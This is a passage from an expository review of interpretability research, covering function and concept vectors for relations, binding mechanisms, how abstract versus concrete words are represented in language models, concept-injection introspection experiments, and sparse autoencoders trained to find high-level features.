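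The function vectors for open-ended prompts formed groups by relation, even across languages, while those for multiple-choice prompts formed one group regardless of relation. Function vectors therefore depend on the prompt's format as well as the relation.

The team suspected that patching was the wrong way to look for the relation, and tried representational similarity analysis, a technique from neuroscience. It ignores the model's answers and compares a head's outputs on different prompts. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two outputs point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Here is an invented example for one head and four prompts:

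| | Opposite, open-ended | Opposite, multiple-choice | Category, open-ended | Category, multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite, open-ended | 1 | | | |
| Opposite, multiple-choice | 0.8 | 1 | | |
| Category, open-ended | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | |
| Category, multiple-choice | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |

Of the six pairs of different prompts, the two that share a relation have the highest similarities, 0.8 and 0.7. To turn this into a score, the researcher gives each pair a target of 1 if it shares a relation and 0 if it doesn't, then calculates the rank correlation between the similarities and the targets. In the example, the correlation is 0.83, which is the maximum possible here because the targets contain ties and the similarities do not.

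Suppose another head's outputs have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 for the pairs that share a format, 0.4 and 0.3 for the pairs that share a relation, and 0.2 and 0.1 for the rest. Its score is 0, even though sharing a relation makes its outputs slightly more alike.

Opiełka and colleagues scored every head in this way, added up the outputs of the best three, and called the sum a concept vector. The best head scored 0.75 on the three verbal relations, which is a strong result because even a perfect head would score only about 0.82 with three equally common relations. The concept vectors for a relation had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages, and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. The vectors often matched the right relation even when the model answered wrongly. This suggests that the heads detect the relation in the examples, but that later layers may not use it well.

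### The missing "previous" and "next"

The team then repeated the analysis for two relations that seem simpler, "previous" and "next". Some prompts used lists the model would have learned, such as days, months, letters and numbers, so that "Monday" was paired with "Tuesday". Others used made-up sequences of letters or words, with a star marking a position and dots as filler. In ". a c . * b . d", for example, the previous letter is "c" and the next is "b".

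No head scored above 0.16, while a perfect head would have scored about 0.87. The concept vectors instead grouped the prompts by the kind of list, or by whether they contained words or letters. The 70B model was still right 98% of the time on the known lists and 62% on the made-up sequences, so it could evidently find the next item without any head that represented "next" the same way across these tasks. It may have memorized that Tuesday follows Monday and used a separate method to find the letter after a star.

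If so, it should struggle with new kinds of sequence. Opiełka and colleagues tested this with letter-string puzzles, in which "abc" becomes "abd" and the model has to work out that "ghi" becomes "ghj". Each prompt included the alphabet to use. This was sometimes the normal one, sometimes one with several letters moved, and sometimes a list of symbols. The 70B model's accuracy on puzzles about "next" was low:

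| Alphabet in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Normal | 35% |
| 2 letters permuted | 10% |
| 5 letters permuted | 5% |
| 10 letters permuted | 0% |
| 20 letters permuted | 0% |
| Symbols | 15% |

Guessing would give about 4% accuracy on the letters and 10% on the symbols. Accuracy on "previous" was so close to zero that the team left that relation out. They concluded that without a reusable concept of "next", the model can't apply what it learned about one list to another.

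The decline fits that explanation, but these figures are weak evidence for it. The team used 20 prompts per alphabet, so 15% on the symbols would be three right answers, only one more than guessing would give. The model also failed most of the puzzles with the normal alphabet, so something besides the unfamiliar order must make them difficult. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may well differ.

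The similarity scores are better evidence, but they don't prove that "next" has no representation. The researchers point out that they tested only linear representations and that the model might encode "previous" and "next" nonlinearly. They conclude that the concepts are either not represented or represented suboptimally. The scoring method would also have missed a head that represented order in general, because a head had to separate "next" from "previous" to score well. It could also have missed a weak but consistent direction for "next" if the words and the format had a larger effect on the head's output, as with the second invented head. A probe trained on weekdays and starred words, then tested on starred letters, might find such a direction.

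### Why patching missed the concept vectors

A year later the same team published a larger study, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026). It covers seven relations: opposites, synonyms, categories, cause and effect, translation, past tenses and plurals. It doesn't include "previous" or "next", so it doesn't test the earlier result for those two. It uses the same three formats and four models (the two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two sizes of Qwen 2.5), with 1,050 prompts in total.

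The new experiments confirmed that function vectors depend on format. For the same relation, the function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular. The heads that make up the two kinds of vector were also almost entirely different. In each model, the team ranked all the heads by their effect in patching and by their similarity score for relations. The top fives of the two rankings had no heads in common, the top 20s shared at most four, and the top 100s shared between 6 and 39.

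Patching within one format may find heads that are specific to that format, but both studies also patched with several formats. The earlier study added French and multiple-choice prompts to the patching data for opposites, and 89% of the top 100 heads stayed the same. The new study copied activations from one format into another, such as from French prompts into multiple-choice ones, in all six combinations in Llama 3.1 70B. The five most effective heads always included at least one of the usual function-vector heads and never any of the top five concept-vector heads.

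To see what each kind of vector does, the researchers wrote ambiguous prompts with three examples of one relation and then two of translation into French. When the relation was "opposite" and the last word was "salty", the 70B model gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. The researchers then added a vector for "opposite" extracted from prompts in one of the three formats. The table shows the token whose probability rose most.

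| Format the vector came from | With the function vector | With the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| French, open-ended | the start of a French opposite, up 31 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
| Multiple-choice | an opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

The function vectors also carried the format of the prompts they came from. One taken from French prompts produced a French opposite, and one taken from multiple-choice prompts produced an opening bracket, the start of an answer such as "(b)". Concept vectors had a similar effect whichever prompts they came from. In a further test with Spanish words, concept vectors from English prompts made the model give the Spanish opposite, so they seem to carry the relation without the language.

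Across all seven relations, function vectors generally had a larger effect when the formats matched, while concept vectors had a smaller but more consistent one. Concept vectors did very little when the prompt contained no examples. In the 2025 experiments, they produced the right answer only 2% of the time in the 70B model, compared with 58% for function vectors. Concept vectors can apparently strengthen a relation already in the prompt, but not introduce one.

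A search for causes can therefore miss the most abstract representation of a concept. Patching gives a head a high score if that head alone can restore the right answer in a prompt whose examples have been shuffled so that they no longer show the relation. Suppose one head only detects that the examples are opposites, and other heads need both this signal and the intact examples to choose an answer. Patching the detector alone would do almost nothing, because the examples would still be shuffled.

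It is also possible that the model hardly uses the concept vectors. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that these vectors could detect a relation that function vectors then apply, or could belong to a backup mechanism that plays little part in normal operation. The steering results don't settle this, because the team multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15 before adding them. Later layers can respond to a signal this strong even if they don't normally depend on the concept vectors.

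### Heads that track places in a pattern

Patching can find an abstract representation if the prompts differ only in the abstract property. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with two simple rules, ABA ("cat dog cat") and ABB ("cat dog dog"). The model saw two complete examples of one rule and the first two words of a third example, such as "red cup", and had to supply the last word. The words were random, so the model couldn't use associations between them to find the answer. Llama 3 70B was right 95% of the time.

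The researchers found three groups of attention heads that together seem to solve the problem. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the words in each example and mark the last one as an A or a B. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads use these marks to predict whether the missing item is an A or a B. In the later layers, retrieval heads find the word that this letter stands for in the current example. If the rule is ABA, the missing item after "red cup" is an A, so the answer is "red".

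The evidence for the marks comes from comparing examples such as "cat dog cat" and "dog cat cat". Both end in "cat", which is an A in the first and a B in the second. When the team copied the heads' outputs at that word from one prompt into the other, the model's answer shifted towards the one that the other rule would give. This should not have happened if the outputs represented only the word "cat". Removing the highest-scoring heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. To get the same result with low-scoring heads from the same layers, the team had to remove almost all the heads in the model.

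This is good evidence that a language model can represent a role separately from the word that fills it, though not perfectly. The outputs of the symbol abstraction heads mostly grouped by role but still contained some information about the word. The symbolic induction heads were largely the same heads that produce function vectors, with a correlation of 0.82 between the two scores. Function vectors change with the prompt's format, and these experiments used only one format, so the marks for A and B may also depend on the format.

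Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on the same kind of rule to see what makes such marks appear. They averaged the activations at the last word of ABA examples, and did the same for ABB examples. They then subtracted one average, added the other, and measured how often the network switched to the answer for the opposite rule, which they called the flip rate. A high flip rate means the network's answer depends on a mark that is the same for all words.

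The flip rate depended strongly on the variety of the training data. It was near 0% after training on 200 examples and 100% after training on 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 words, the networks solved the task but had a flip rate of only 5%, compared with close to 100% for vocabularies of 500 or more. Training on ten rules instead of two raised the flip rate for the 100-word vocabulary to 95%. The design of the network mattered much less, and even networks without attention heads developed the marks.

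When the data were less varied, the networks learned other ways to get the right answers. In one experiment, half the words appeared only as A and the other half only as B. The networks were still almost always right on new examples of this kind, but their flip rate was close to zero. With a small vocabulary, they failed when the researchers reversed the words' roles.

Li and Webb's results suggest why Llama might lack a general representation of "next", though they did not study that relation. Ordinary text repeats a few ordered lists, such as the days of the week and the alphabet, and a model could learn each one separately and still predict text well. More training might produce a general representation, since the small-vocabulary networks did eventually develop the marks when trained for much longer.

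### Same and different in pictures

"Same" is an interesting test because no linear probe can read it from two separate values until the network has compared them. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) investigated where this comparison happens in vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. They mainly studied versions of CLIP, a model trained on a large number of captioned images, which they trained further on their own tasks.

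In the harder task, each picture contained two pairs of simple coloured shapes. The shapes in a pair could match or differ, and the model had to classify whether both pairs showed the same relation. The correct answer was "same" if both pairs matched or both differed. The model's accuracy was at least 97%.

In the early layers, attention stayed mostly within each object. It then moved to the other object in the pair, and after that to the other pair, as expected if the model were following those steps. The team trained linear probes to detect whether a pair matched, and the probes were almost perfect from about layer 5. Adding the probe's direction for "different" to a matching pair at that layer reliably made the model answer as though the pair did not match. As a control, they added the direction for "same" to matching pairs, which had little effect. One direction worked for pairs of any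 colour and shape, so "same" had become about as easy to find as a concrete concept.

After layer 5, the probes stayed accurate, but adding the direction soon stopped affecting the answer. The activations still contained the information, but the model apparently no longer used it. A researcher who chose a layer by the probe's accuracy alone could easily pick one where adding the direction has no effect.

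But the model's concept of "same" was not fully general. In the simpler task with just two objects, the team replaced the colour or shape information with artificial vectors. The comparison still worked fairly well when the artificial vectors were sums of familiar ones, but it failed when they were random. Not every network learned the concept. One trained from scratch on the harder task scored 50.1%, which is chance. Adding training objectives that encouraged the network to separate colour from shape and to compare objects in stages raised the score to 94.1%.

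Lepori and colleagues trained their models on this relation, so the results show that "same" can have a direction, but not that an ordinary model will have one. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) studied models without such training. They showed each model two sample pictures that shared a nonsense name. Both pictures might show, for example, a row of objects in the pattern small, large, small. The model then had to choose which of two new pictures the name also applied to. One repeated the pattern with new objects, and the other reused the old objects in a different pattern.

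GPT-5.4 always chose the picture with the same pattern. The smallest Qwen3.5 model did so 50% of the time, and the larger 9-billion-parameter model did so 89.3% of the time. The team compared the models' activations for the four pictures, using a similarity analysis like that of Opiełka and colleagues. In the larger model's early layers, the samples were most similar to the picture with the same objects. In later layers, they became more similar to the picture with the same pattern. This change never happened in the smallest model.

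In another model, Gemma 4 26B, the researchers used patching to find the heads that most favoured the matching pattern. Disabling three of them reduced the accuracy of the model's direct answers to chance. The patching experiment swapped the two answer options, so in principle it could have found heads that carry the answer's letter instead of the relation. But with the three heads disabled, the model was still right 100% of the time when it could reason in writing before it answered, so it didn't need them to name a letter. It could also work out the relation in another way, with the help of what it had written. Finding no relational heads in a model would therefore not prove that it can't use the relation.

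### Who did what to whom

Even a complete list of a model's active features can leave out how those features are related. Chalmers made this point about propositions, and *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) makes it about vectors. Suppose (1, 0) represents a duck and (0, 1) a capybara. Their sum, (1, 1), could represent a duck sitting on a capybara or a capybara sitting on a duck. Adding a third feature for "on top of" wouldn't help, because it would be active in both cases.

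One solution is to give each role its own part of the activation. If the first two numbers describe the animal on top and the last two the animal underneath, the scenes become (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). More generally, a network can use two fixed matrices A and B to combine the vectors x and y into

r = Ax + By

which usually changes when x and y trade places. A sparse autoencoder trained on such activations would tend to find two duck features, one for each role. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features. A researcher who labelled both of them "duck" would lose the information about which animal was on top.

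A network could also give every combination of two features its own direction. With 1,000 features, there would be a million possible combinations, most of them too rare for a sparse autoencoder to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas describe their arguments as conjectural, and it is unclear how often real networks use either method. There is better evidence for another method they discuss, attaching matching tags to things that belong together.

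Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found such tags in a version of LLaMA with about 30 billion parameters. They gave it short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the French capital and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To say which city Bob lives in, the model has to connect Bob with Thailand and not with France. Psychologists call this the binding problem. According to Feng and Steinhardt, the model adds one tag to the activations for Alice and France and another to those for Bob and Thailand. The activation for a country is then roughly

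f(country) + b(k)

where f(country) depends only on the country and b(k) is the tag for the kth pair. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country with Bob's tag.

If this is right, swapping the two tags should make the model confuse the pairs. To swap them, the researchers estimated the difference between the tags by averaging over many texts, then added it to the activation for the first country and subtracted it from the activation for the second. The model's accuracy fell from 99% to 0% on questions about the first person and from 100% to 3% on questions about the second. When they also swapped the people's tags, accuracy returned to 97% and 99%. Using random vectors instead had almost no effect.

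When the researchers altered the model's position information to swap the two people's positions, its answers hardly changed, so the tags were not just records of word position. Tags from one task also worked in others. Every sufficiently large model in two families used them, although one question-answering task relied on a different mechanism.

A tag of this kind means little more than "goes with the other thing that has this tag". It contains no information about Bob or Thailand, and in another text the same tag could connect a box with its contents. Someone trying to label it from the texts where it is strongest would probably find no common topic. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that ordinary probes and sparse autoencoders could miss such tags, because the useful information is whether two of them match. The probes that correctly identified Italy as the country where Greg lives did so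 by testing for this match.

Later experiments showed that the tags are only part of the explanation. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) identified a part of the activation space that mainly encodes the order in which things are mentioned, and showed that changing that part changes which things the model connects. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, showed that order becomes unreliable in long lists and that models then combine it with two other mechanisms.

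To separate the three, they used pairs of texts like these:

- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the second text into the first. If this activation carries the position of the answer, "second in the list", the model should output "jam". If it carries the name "Ann", the model should output "ale", which Ann loves in the first text. If it points directly to the answer "pie", the model should output "pie".

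When the list contained 20 groups, each linking three things, position determined the answer near the beginning and the end, but accounted for only about 20% of the results in the middle. There the model relied more on the name and the direct pointer. Nine models showed a similar pattern. A simple formula that combined all three mechanisms reproduced the models' predictions with 95% agreement. A researcher who studied only short lists could conclude that position alone explained the results, as some earlier work had suggested.

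In *Slot Machines*, a study of binding, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found that the activation at one token can describe two people at once, the current one and the one before, in separate "slots". Questions about one person depend on the slot for the current person, while a question such as "Who came after Alice?" depends on both. A model may therefore be able to work out what comes next by comparing two slots, without a feature for "next" that stays the same across different kinds of list. They also found that the activations contain more of this information than the model uses, so a probe could detect a connection between two people that doesn't influence the model's answer.

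## Comparisons of abstract and concrete words

"Justice" is abstract in a different way from "opposite" or "next". The concept has a fixed name, but nobody can see or touch it. If concepts were harder to find inside a model when they lack a sensory image, the difference should appear in comparisons of many words with known concreteness ratings. Several studies have made such comparisons, mostly for other reasons, but none trained a separate probe for each of a large set of words and compared the probes' accuracy, so the evidence is indirect.

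### How context moves a word's activation

The most relevant study is *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026). They asked whether a concept has a stable position in a model's activation space. They took about 1,000 words with concreteness ratings and put each one at the end of six short prompts. One prompt was neutral ("Thinking of the following concept:"). The other five mentioned the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes or general knowledge about it.

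The activation at the word reflects the phrase before it. The shift that prompt τ causes in word w is

φ(w, τ) = r(w, τ) − r(w, neutral)

where r is the activation at the word. If a prompt affected every word in the same way, all of its shifts would be identical. In fact they pointed in quite different directions. The angle between a word's shift and the average shift was typically between 38° and 50°, depending on the model and the layer, whereas random directions would give about 90°.

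The team then correlated this angle with concreteness in four models, at three depths in each:

| Model | 25% of the way through | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.41 | −0.24 | −0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.36 | −0.32 | −0.25 |
| Ministral 3 8B | −0.32 | −0.25 | −0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.22 | −0.23 | −0.28 |

All the correlations are negative, so abstract words tended to shift in more unusual directions. They did not consistently shift further, since the correlation between concreteness and the size of the shift ranged from −0.13 to 0.22 and changed sign between layers in all four models. The size depended more on how many close neighbours a word had, and words with many neighbours shifted less. The researchers had chosen the words so that concreteness and closeness to neighbours were almost uncorrelated, so neither result explains the other.

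Hu and colleagues suggest that abstract concepts lack strong perceptual grounding, so they move in more variable directions from one context to another. Their measure doesn't quite show this, because it compares a word with other words in the same context, not with itself in other contexts. "Justice" could depart from the average in the same way in every context and still get a high score. The prompts may also suit some words better than others. The sensory properties of a carpet are easy to think of, but those of justice are much less clear. However, the relationship held for all five prompts, so the one about sensory properties can't be the whole explanation.

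### The cost of using one vector per concept

Many methods represent a concept by a single vector. A researcher might record the activation for "justice" in neutral sentences, for example, and then look for the same pattern in legal documents. If the new context moved all words in the same way, the researcher could subtract the average shift and carry on. The part of a word's shift that is perpendicular to the average would remain. For a shift of length 1 at an angle θ to the average, the best correction leaves a remainder of length

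sin θ

Suppose the angle is 40° for a concrete word and 50° for an abstract one. The remainders are then 0.64 and 0.77. The abstract word's remainder is about a fifth larger, but the correction is far from perfect for either word.

A probe can still work despite a remainder of this size, because the remainder changes the probe's score only to the extent that it lies along the probe's direction. A probe trained on examples from many contexts can learn to ignore directions that vary with context. A vector taken from a single prompt can't exclude those directions in this way, because it isn't trained across contexts.

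The effect of concreteness is also modest. A correlation of −0.21 accounts for about 4% of the variation between words, and one of −0.41 for about 17%. If the data are roughly normally distributed, the more abstract of two randomly chosen words would have the more unusual shift between 57% and 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. Many abstract words must therefore behave more predictably than many concrete ones.

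Hu and colleagues used the similarities between shifts in one model to predict the shifts of other words in three different models. The predictions were much better than those made with shuffled similarities, so the unusual shifts were not just noise. In principle, a method could correct for context word by word. The study didn't test probes or steering, so it is unknown how much accuracy either would lose on abstract words.

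A different measure gives a less regular pattern. Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026), in *Grounded Concreteness*, sorted words into five levels of concreteness and measured how widely the words at each level were scattered in a model's last layer. In the text-only Llama 3.1 8B, the most concrete words were the least scattered, with an average distance of 0.76. The most abstract words came next, at 0.87, and the three levels in between ranged from 0.94 to 0.99. Words of middling concreteness may be the most mixed group, since many have both a physical and an abstract sense. The distances were measured on a two-dimensional map of the activations, which can distort them, and abstract words can be tightly grouped without each one being easy to find.

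The same study tested whether training on images helps, using versions of the Llama models that had received such training. These versions answered more text-only questions correctly, and their lead was largest on the most concrete questions. But their words were less scattered at every level of concreteness, and the distance for the most abstract words fell from 0.87 to 0.75, so training on images apparently changed how the models arranged abstract words too.

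### Concreteness as a direction

Concreteness is a fairly abstract property, and models seem to have a direction for it. Ghosh and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, gave four models sentences from Wikipedia and asked how concrete one noun in each was. At every layer, they recorded the activation at the end of the question and subtracted the average for abstract nouns from the average for concrete ones. They then found the single axis that best summarised the differences.

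A test of the axis used 500 pairs of sentences in which the same noun had a literal meaning in one and a figurative meaning in the other. For example, "window" might mean a pane of glass in one sentence and a view of a company's plans in the other. From the middle layers on, the literal use scored higher than the figurative one about 90% of the time. Because both sentences used the same noun, the axis can't simply reflect which words people rate as concrete.

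Steering along this axis also had an effect, which was larger toward literal language than toward figurative language. When Llama 3.1 8B rewrote 100 figurative sentences, 42 came out literal without steering and 71 with it. Steering the other way turned only 12 of 100 literal sentences into figurative ones, compared with none without steering. Inventing a metaphor is probably harder than removing one. Ghosh and Jiang acknowledge that the axis may include properties that only correlate with concreteness. On one collection of metonyms, where a word such as "church" stands for the people in it, the axis scored only 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

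A model can have an axis for concreteness without having a direction for each abstract concept. It could place "justice", "mercy" and "equality" at the abstract end but fail to separate them from one another. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a concept needs a sensory image to have a direction, because no one can see the difference between the literal and figurative senses of "window".

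Concreteness also explains some of the agreement between people and models about which words are similar. In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (Iaia, Choksi and colleagues, 2025), 40 German speakers picked the odd one out from groups of three nouns. The researchers used these choices to estimate how similar people found each pair of nouns, then compared the estimates with similarities from five sets of word vectors. The correlations ranged from 0.14 for GPT-2 to 0.53 for word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.

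They then removed from each word vector everything that a linear formula could predict from the word's concreteness. The correlations with human judgements fell by 20.6% on average. Removing word length, frequency or similarity of spelling never lowered them by more than 7.6%. So people and models agree partly because both separate abstract words from concrete ones, but most of the agreement remains without concreteness. The test used only 40 nouns, and the researchers had picked some of them for their very high or low concreteness, which would tend to make concreteness look important. They also took the vectors from before the models had processed any context.

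There is some evidence that models resemble people more closely on concrete properties than on abstract ones. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) compared Llama 2 7B with brain activity from seven people and found that concrete properties of meaning accounted for more of what the two had in common than abstract properties did. When interpretability researchers label features with human concepts, the labels might therefore fit concrete features better. The result doesn't show that the model represents abstract properties less clearly, since a representation can be clear without resembling a human one.

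### Pictures of abstract words

Some methods do put abstract concepts at a large disadvantage. Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, was an influential early way to label the units of a vision network. It used images in which people had marked the regions that contained particular objects, parts, materials, textures or colours. For each unit, it found the regions that made the unit most active and measured how well they matched the marked ones:

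score = area in both regions / area in at least one region

If a unit is active over 30 squares of an image, a lamp covers 50, and the two regions share 20, they cover 60 squares in total and the score is 20/60, or 0.33. A unit counted as a lamp detector if its score for lamps across the whole collection was high enough.

Network Dissection can test whether a unit detects lamps because people can agree on where a lamp is in an image, but they can't outline justice in a photograph of a courtroom. If an annotator outlined the judge instead, a high score would show only that the unit detects judges. Network Dissection could therefore fail to find a concept like justice even in a network that represented it well.

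Images of the same abstract noun also have less in common than images of the same concrete noun. In *Unveiling the mystery of visual attributes of concrete and abstract concepts*, Tater, Schulte im Walde and Frassinelli (2024) collected up to 25 images from Bing for each of about 500 very concrete and 500 very abstract nouns. They used a vision transformer to turn each image into a vector, then found each image's 25 nearest neighbours in the whole collection. Images of the same noun made up 26.4% of the neighbours for concrete nouns and 2.8% for abstract nouns.

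Chance would give a figure of about 0.1%, so even the images for abstract nouns had something in common. The gap also depended on the source of the images. With 25 Flickr photographs per noun, the figures were 6.7% for concrete nouns and 3.7% for abstract ones. When the researchers compared only the colours of these photographs, the abstract nouns did slightly better. The transformer had learned to recognise 1,000 categories, nearly all of them kinds of object, which may have helped it with concrete nouns.

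Tater and colleagues examined why images of the same noun differ so much. Some nouns have several senses, and others are also the titles of films or television programmes. People also choose different symbols for the same idea. One picture for "equality" showed six colourful hands, and most people asked to describe it in one word mentioned the colours. Images for words such as "intention" often just contained the written word. A probe trained on such images could score well by detecting the written word, which is a surface cue.

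### Injecting "justice" into a model

Language models don't need an image of justice to represent the concept, and one experiment found an advantage for abstract words. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Claude models could report changes to their own activations. Lindsey made a vector for each concept by recording the model's activation after the request "Tell me about [word]" and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its activations, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added the vector while the model read and answered the question.

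To succeed, the model had to report noticing something before it first mentioned the concept, and then name the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 did this about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", it denied noticing anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

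Lindsey also compared several categories of 50 concepts each. Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice", "betrayal" and "tradition", though it had some success in every category. This suggests that abstract concepts have usable vectors. But the categories differed in more than abstractness. Lindsey noticed that concepts with some emotional content seemed to work especially well, and "betrayal" is more emotional than most concrete nouns. Another language model judged the answers, and it may be easier to give an acceptable answer for an abstract noun, which often has several near-synonyms.

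*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. Qwen3 235B reported an injection in up to 54% of its coherent answers, depending on the layer, but named the right concept at most 14% of the time. Its wrong guesses were "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also the most common wrong guess from Llama 3.1 405B, at 21.3%. Excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were still more concrete than the injected concepts, with an average concreteness rating of 4.06 compared with 3.70.

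Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models can often detect that something unusual has happened without being able to identify it, and then default to a common, concrete and pleasant word. Correct answers tended to come later in the response than wrong ones. When the researchers stopped the injection just before the model began to answer, the model detected the injection about as often as before, but mentioned the right concept much less often at the later layers.

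This makes the result for abstract nouns less likely to be luck. A model that guesses concrete words by default will sometimes name a concrete concept correctly by accident, but it will rarely name "justice" that way. If Claude also guesses concrete words by default, those guesses can't explain its advantage on abstract nouns. It is unclear whether the open models share this advantage, because their results aren't broken down by concreteness. The ten concepts that each model detected most often included abstract words, such as "situation" and "effect" for Qwen and "privilege" and "coincidence" for Llama, but also the concrete words "artist" and "forest".

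### Whether the model notices or just says yes

A more serious objection is that an injection might just make a model more likely to say "yes". *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha et al., 2026) tested this on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. At one setting, the model seemed to detect injections with 97.3% accuracy. But the injection raised the log-odds of "yes" over "no" by 3.19 on the question about injected thoughts and by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases correlated at 0.999. The apparent detection therefore came entirely from a general shift towards "yes".

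The same model did well on a task where saying "yes" doesn't help. The researchers injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. It was correct in up to 88% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing. It was right every time for "origami" at certain settings, and for "illusions" and "recursion" at others, so abstract concepts could be as easy to locate as concrete ones. But the model can locate an injection by noticing a disturbance, without recognising what the vector stands for.

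Lindsey ran a similar check on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions. Lederman and Mahowald also found little general bias toward "yes" in their two models, but they found more when the question resembled the original one. At one setting, Qwen answered "yes" 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, though it still reported injections into itself more often.

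*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) provides further evidence against a simple bias in Gemma 3 27B, a model of intermediate size. If a single "yes" direction explained everything, adding a vector and adding its opposite could not both make the model report an injection. For pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, the researchers added the difference between the two concept vectors and, separately, its reverse. In 23.3% of the pairs, the model reported an injection both times. The study also found that the model uses largely different mechanisms to notice an injection and to name the concept, and that the naming mechanisms are in later layers.

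Most of this dispute is about introspection, and its outcome doesn't affect whether a vector for "justice" exists. Hahami and colleagues point out that adding a concept's vector directly raises the probability of related words, so a model could name the concept without having examined its own state. That is a good reason to doubt that the model is introspecting, but a vector that makes a model talk about justice must still contain something specific to justice.

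The vector could represent the word "justice" more than the concept, because it came from a request containing that word, and the test was whether the model would produce the word or something close to it. A better test would use descriptions of fair and unfair trials that never mention justice. Hahami and colleagues built some of their vectors this way. For "betrayal", they contrasted sentences in which, for example, a friend reveals a secret with sentences in which the friend keeps it. However, they used these vectors to test whether the model could locate an injection, not whether it could name the concept.

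For sense 1, where a concept has no sensory image, the comparisons suggest that abstract concepts are at most slightly harder to find in language models. Context shifts the representations of abstract words in somewhat less predictable directions, but a single vector can still be enough to make a model name one. The disadvantage is large for methods that need to point to part of a picture. All of this evidence is about words, though, and a model that has a vector for the word "justice" may still lack one that is active whenever someone is treated unjustly.

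## Searches for features without labels

If a model has a feature that is active whenever someone suffers an injustice, researchers could in principle find it without supplying the word "justice". Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn their dictionaries from activations alone, and researchers can sample entries at random and look at what activates them. A random sample is also more representative of the dictionary than the striking examples that researchers tend to publish.

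### How many features go beyond words and formatting

A feature that activates on the word "wait" might be responding to the word itself or to a writer giving up one plan and trying another, since people often write "wait" when they change plans. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate such cases in *Beyond Token Scale*. They drew 1,000 features at random from a dictionary of 65,536 for the language model Qwen3.5 9B. For each feature, another language model read ten passages that strongly activated the feature, taken from different documents. The feature counted as high-level if a single semantic or functional concept explained at least six of the ten passages and no surface rule was enough to explain the pattern. Surface rules included exact words, fixed phrases, names, punctuation, formatting and local grammar.

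In a standard SAE, 17.2% of the sampled features passed. Given the sample size, the share in the whole dictionary is probably between 15% and 20%.

High-level features are not necessarily abstract in the psychologists' sense. The high-level category would include a feature for volcanic eruptions, which people can see, and exclude one for plural nouns, even though nobody can see plurality. Wang and colleagues didn't rate the concepts for concreteness, so the share of features that lack a sensory image could be higher or lower than 17.2%.

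The figure might be low because the model represents few high-level concepts, or because SAE training favors other features. A standard SAE has to reconstruct the activation at every token, and much of that activation is about the token itself. Suppose each token's activation in a four-token passage has strength 1 along a direction for the passage's topic and strength 3 along a direction for the token's own word, with all the directions perpendicular. On each token, an SAE entry for the word removes 3² = 9 units of squared error, while an entry for the topic removes only 1. In the average of the four activations, the topic still has strength 1, but each word has strength 3/4, so a word entry removes only about 0.56. In a passage of 128 tokens, an entry for a word that occurs once would remove about 0.0005.

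Wang and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on activations averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. The share of high-level features rose to 34.8%. The model, the billion tokens of training text and the dictionary size were unchanged, so much of the shortage must come from the standard method rather than the model.

Averaging doesn't remove words that recur throughout a passage, so another version, Cross-Chunk, had to predict the average activation of a neighbouring passage from the same document. The model read the two passages separately, so the SAE could do well only by using what they had in common, such as their subject. The researchers tested whether its features could match two passages from the same document that shared few words. The right passage was among the top five of 749 candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best SAE trained on single tokens.

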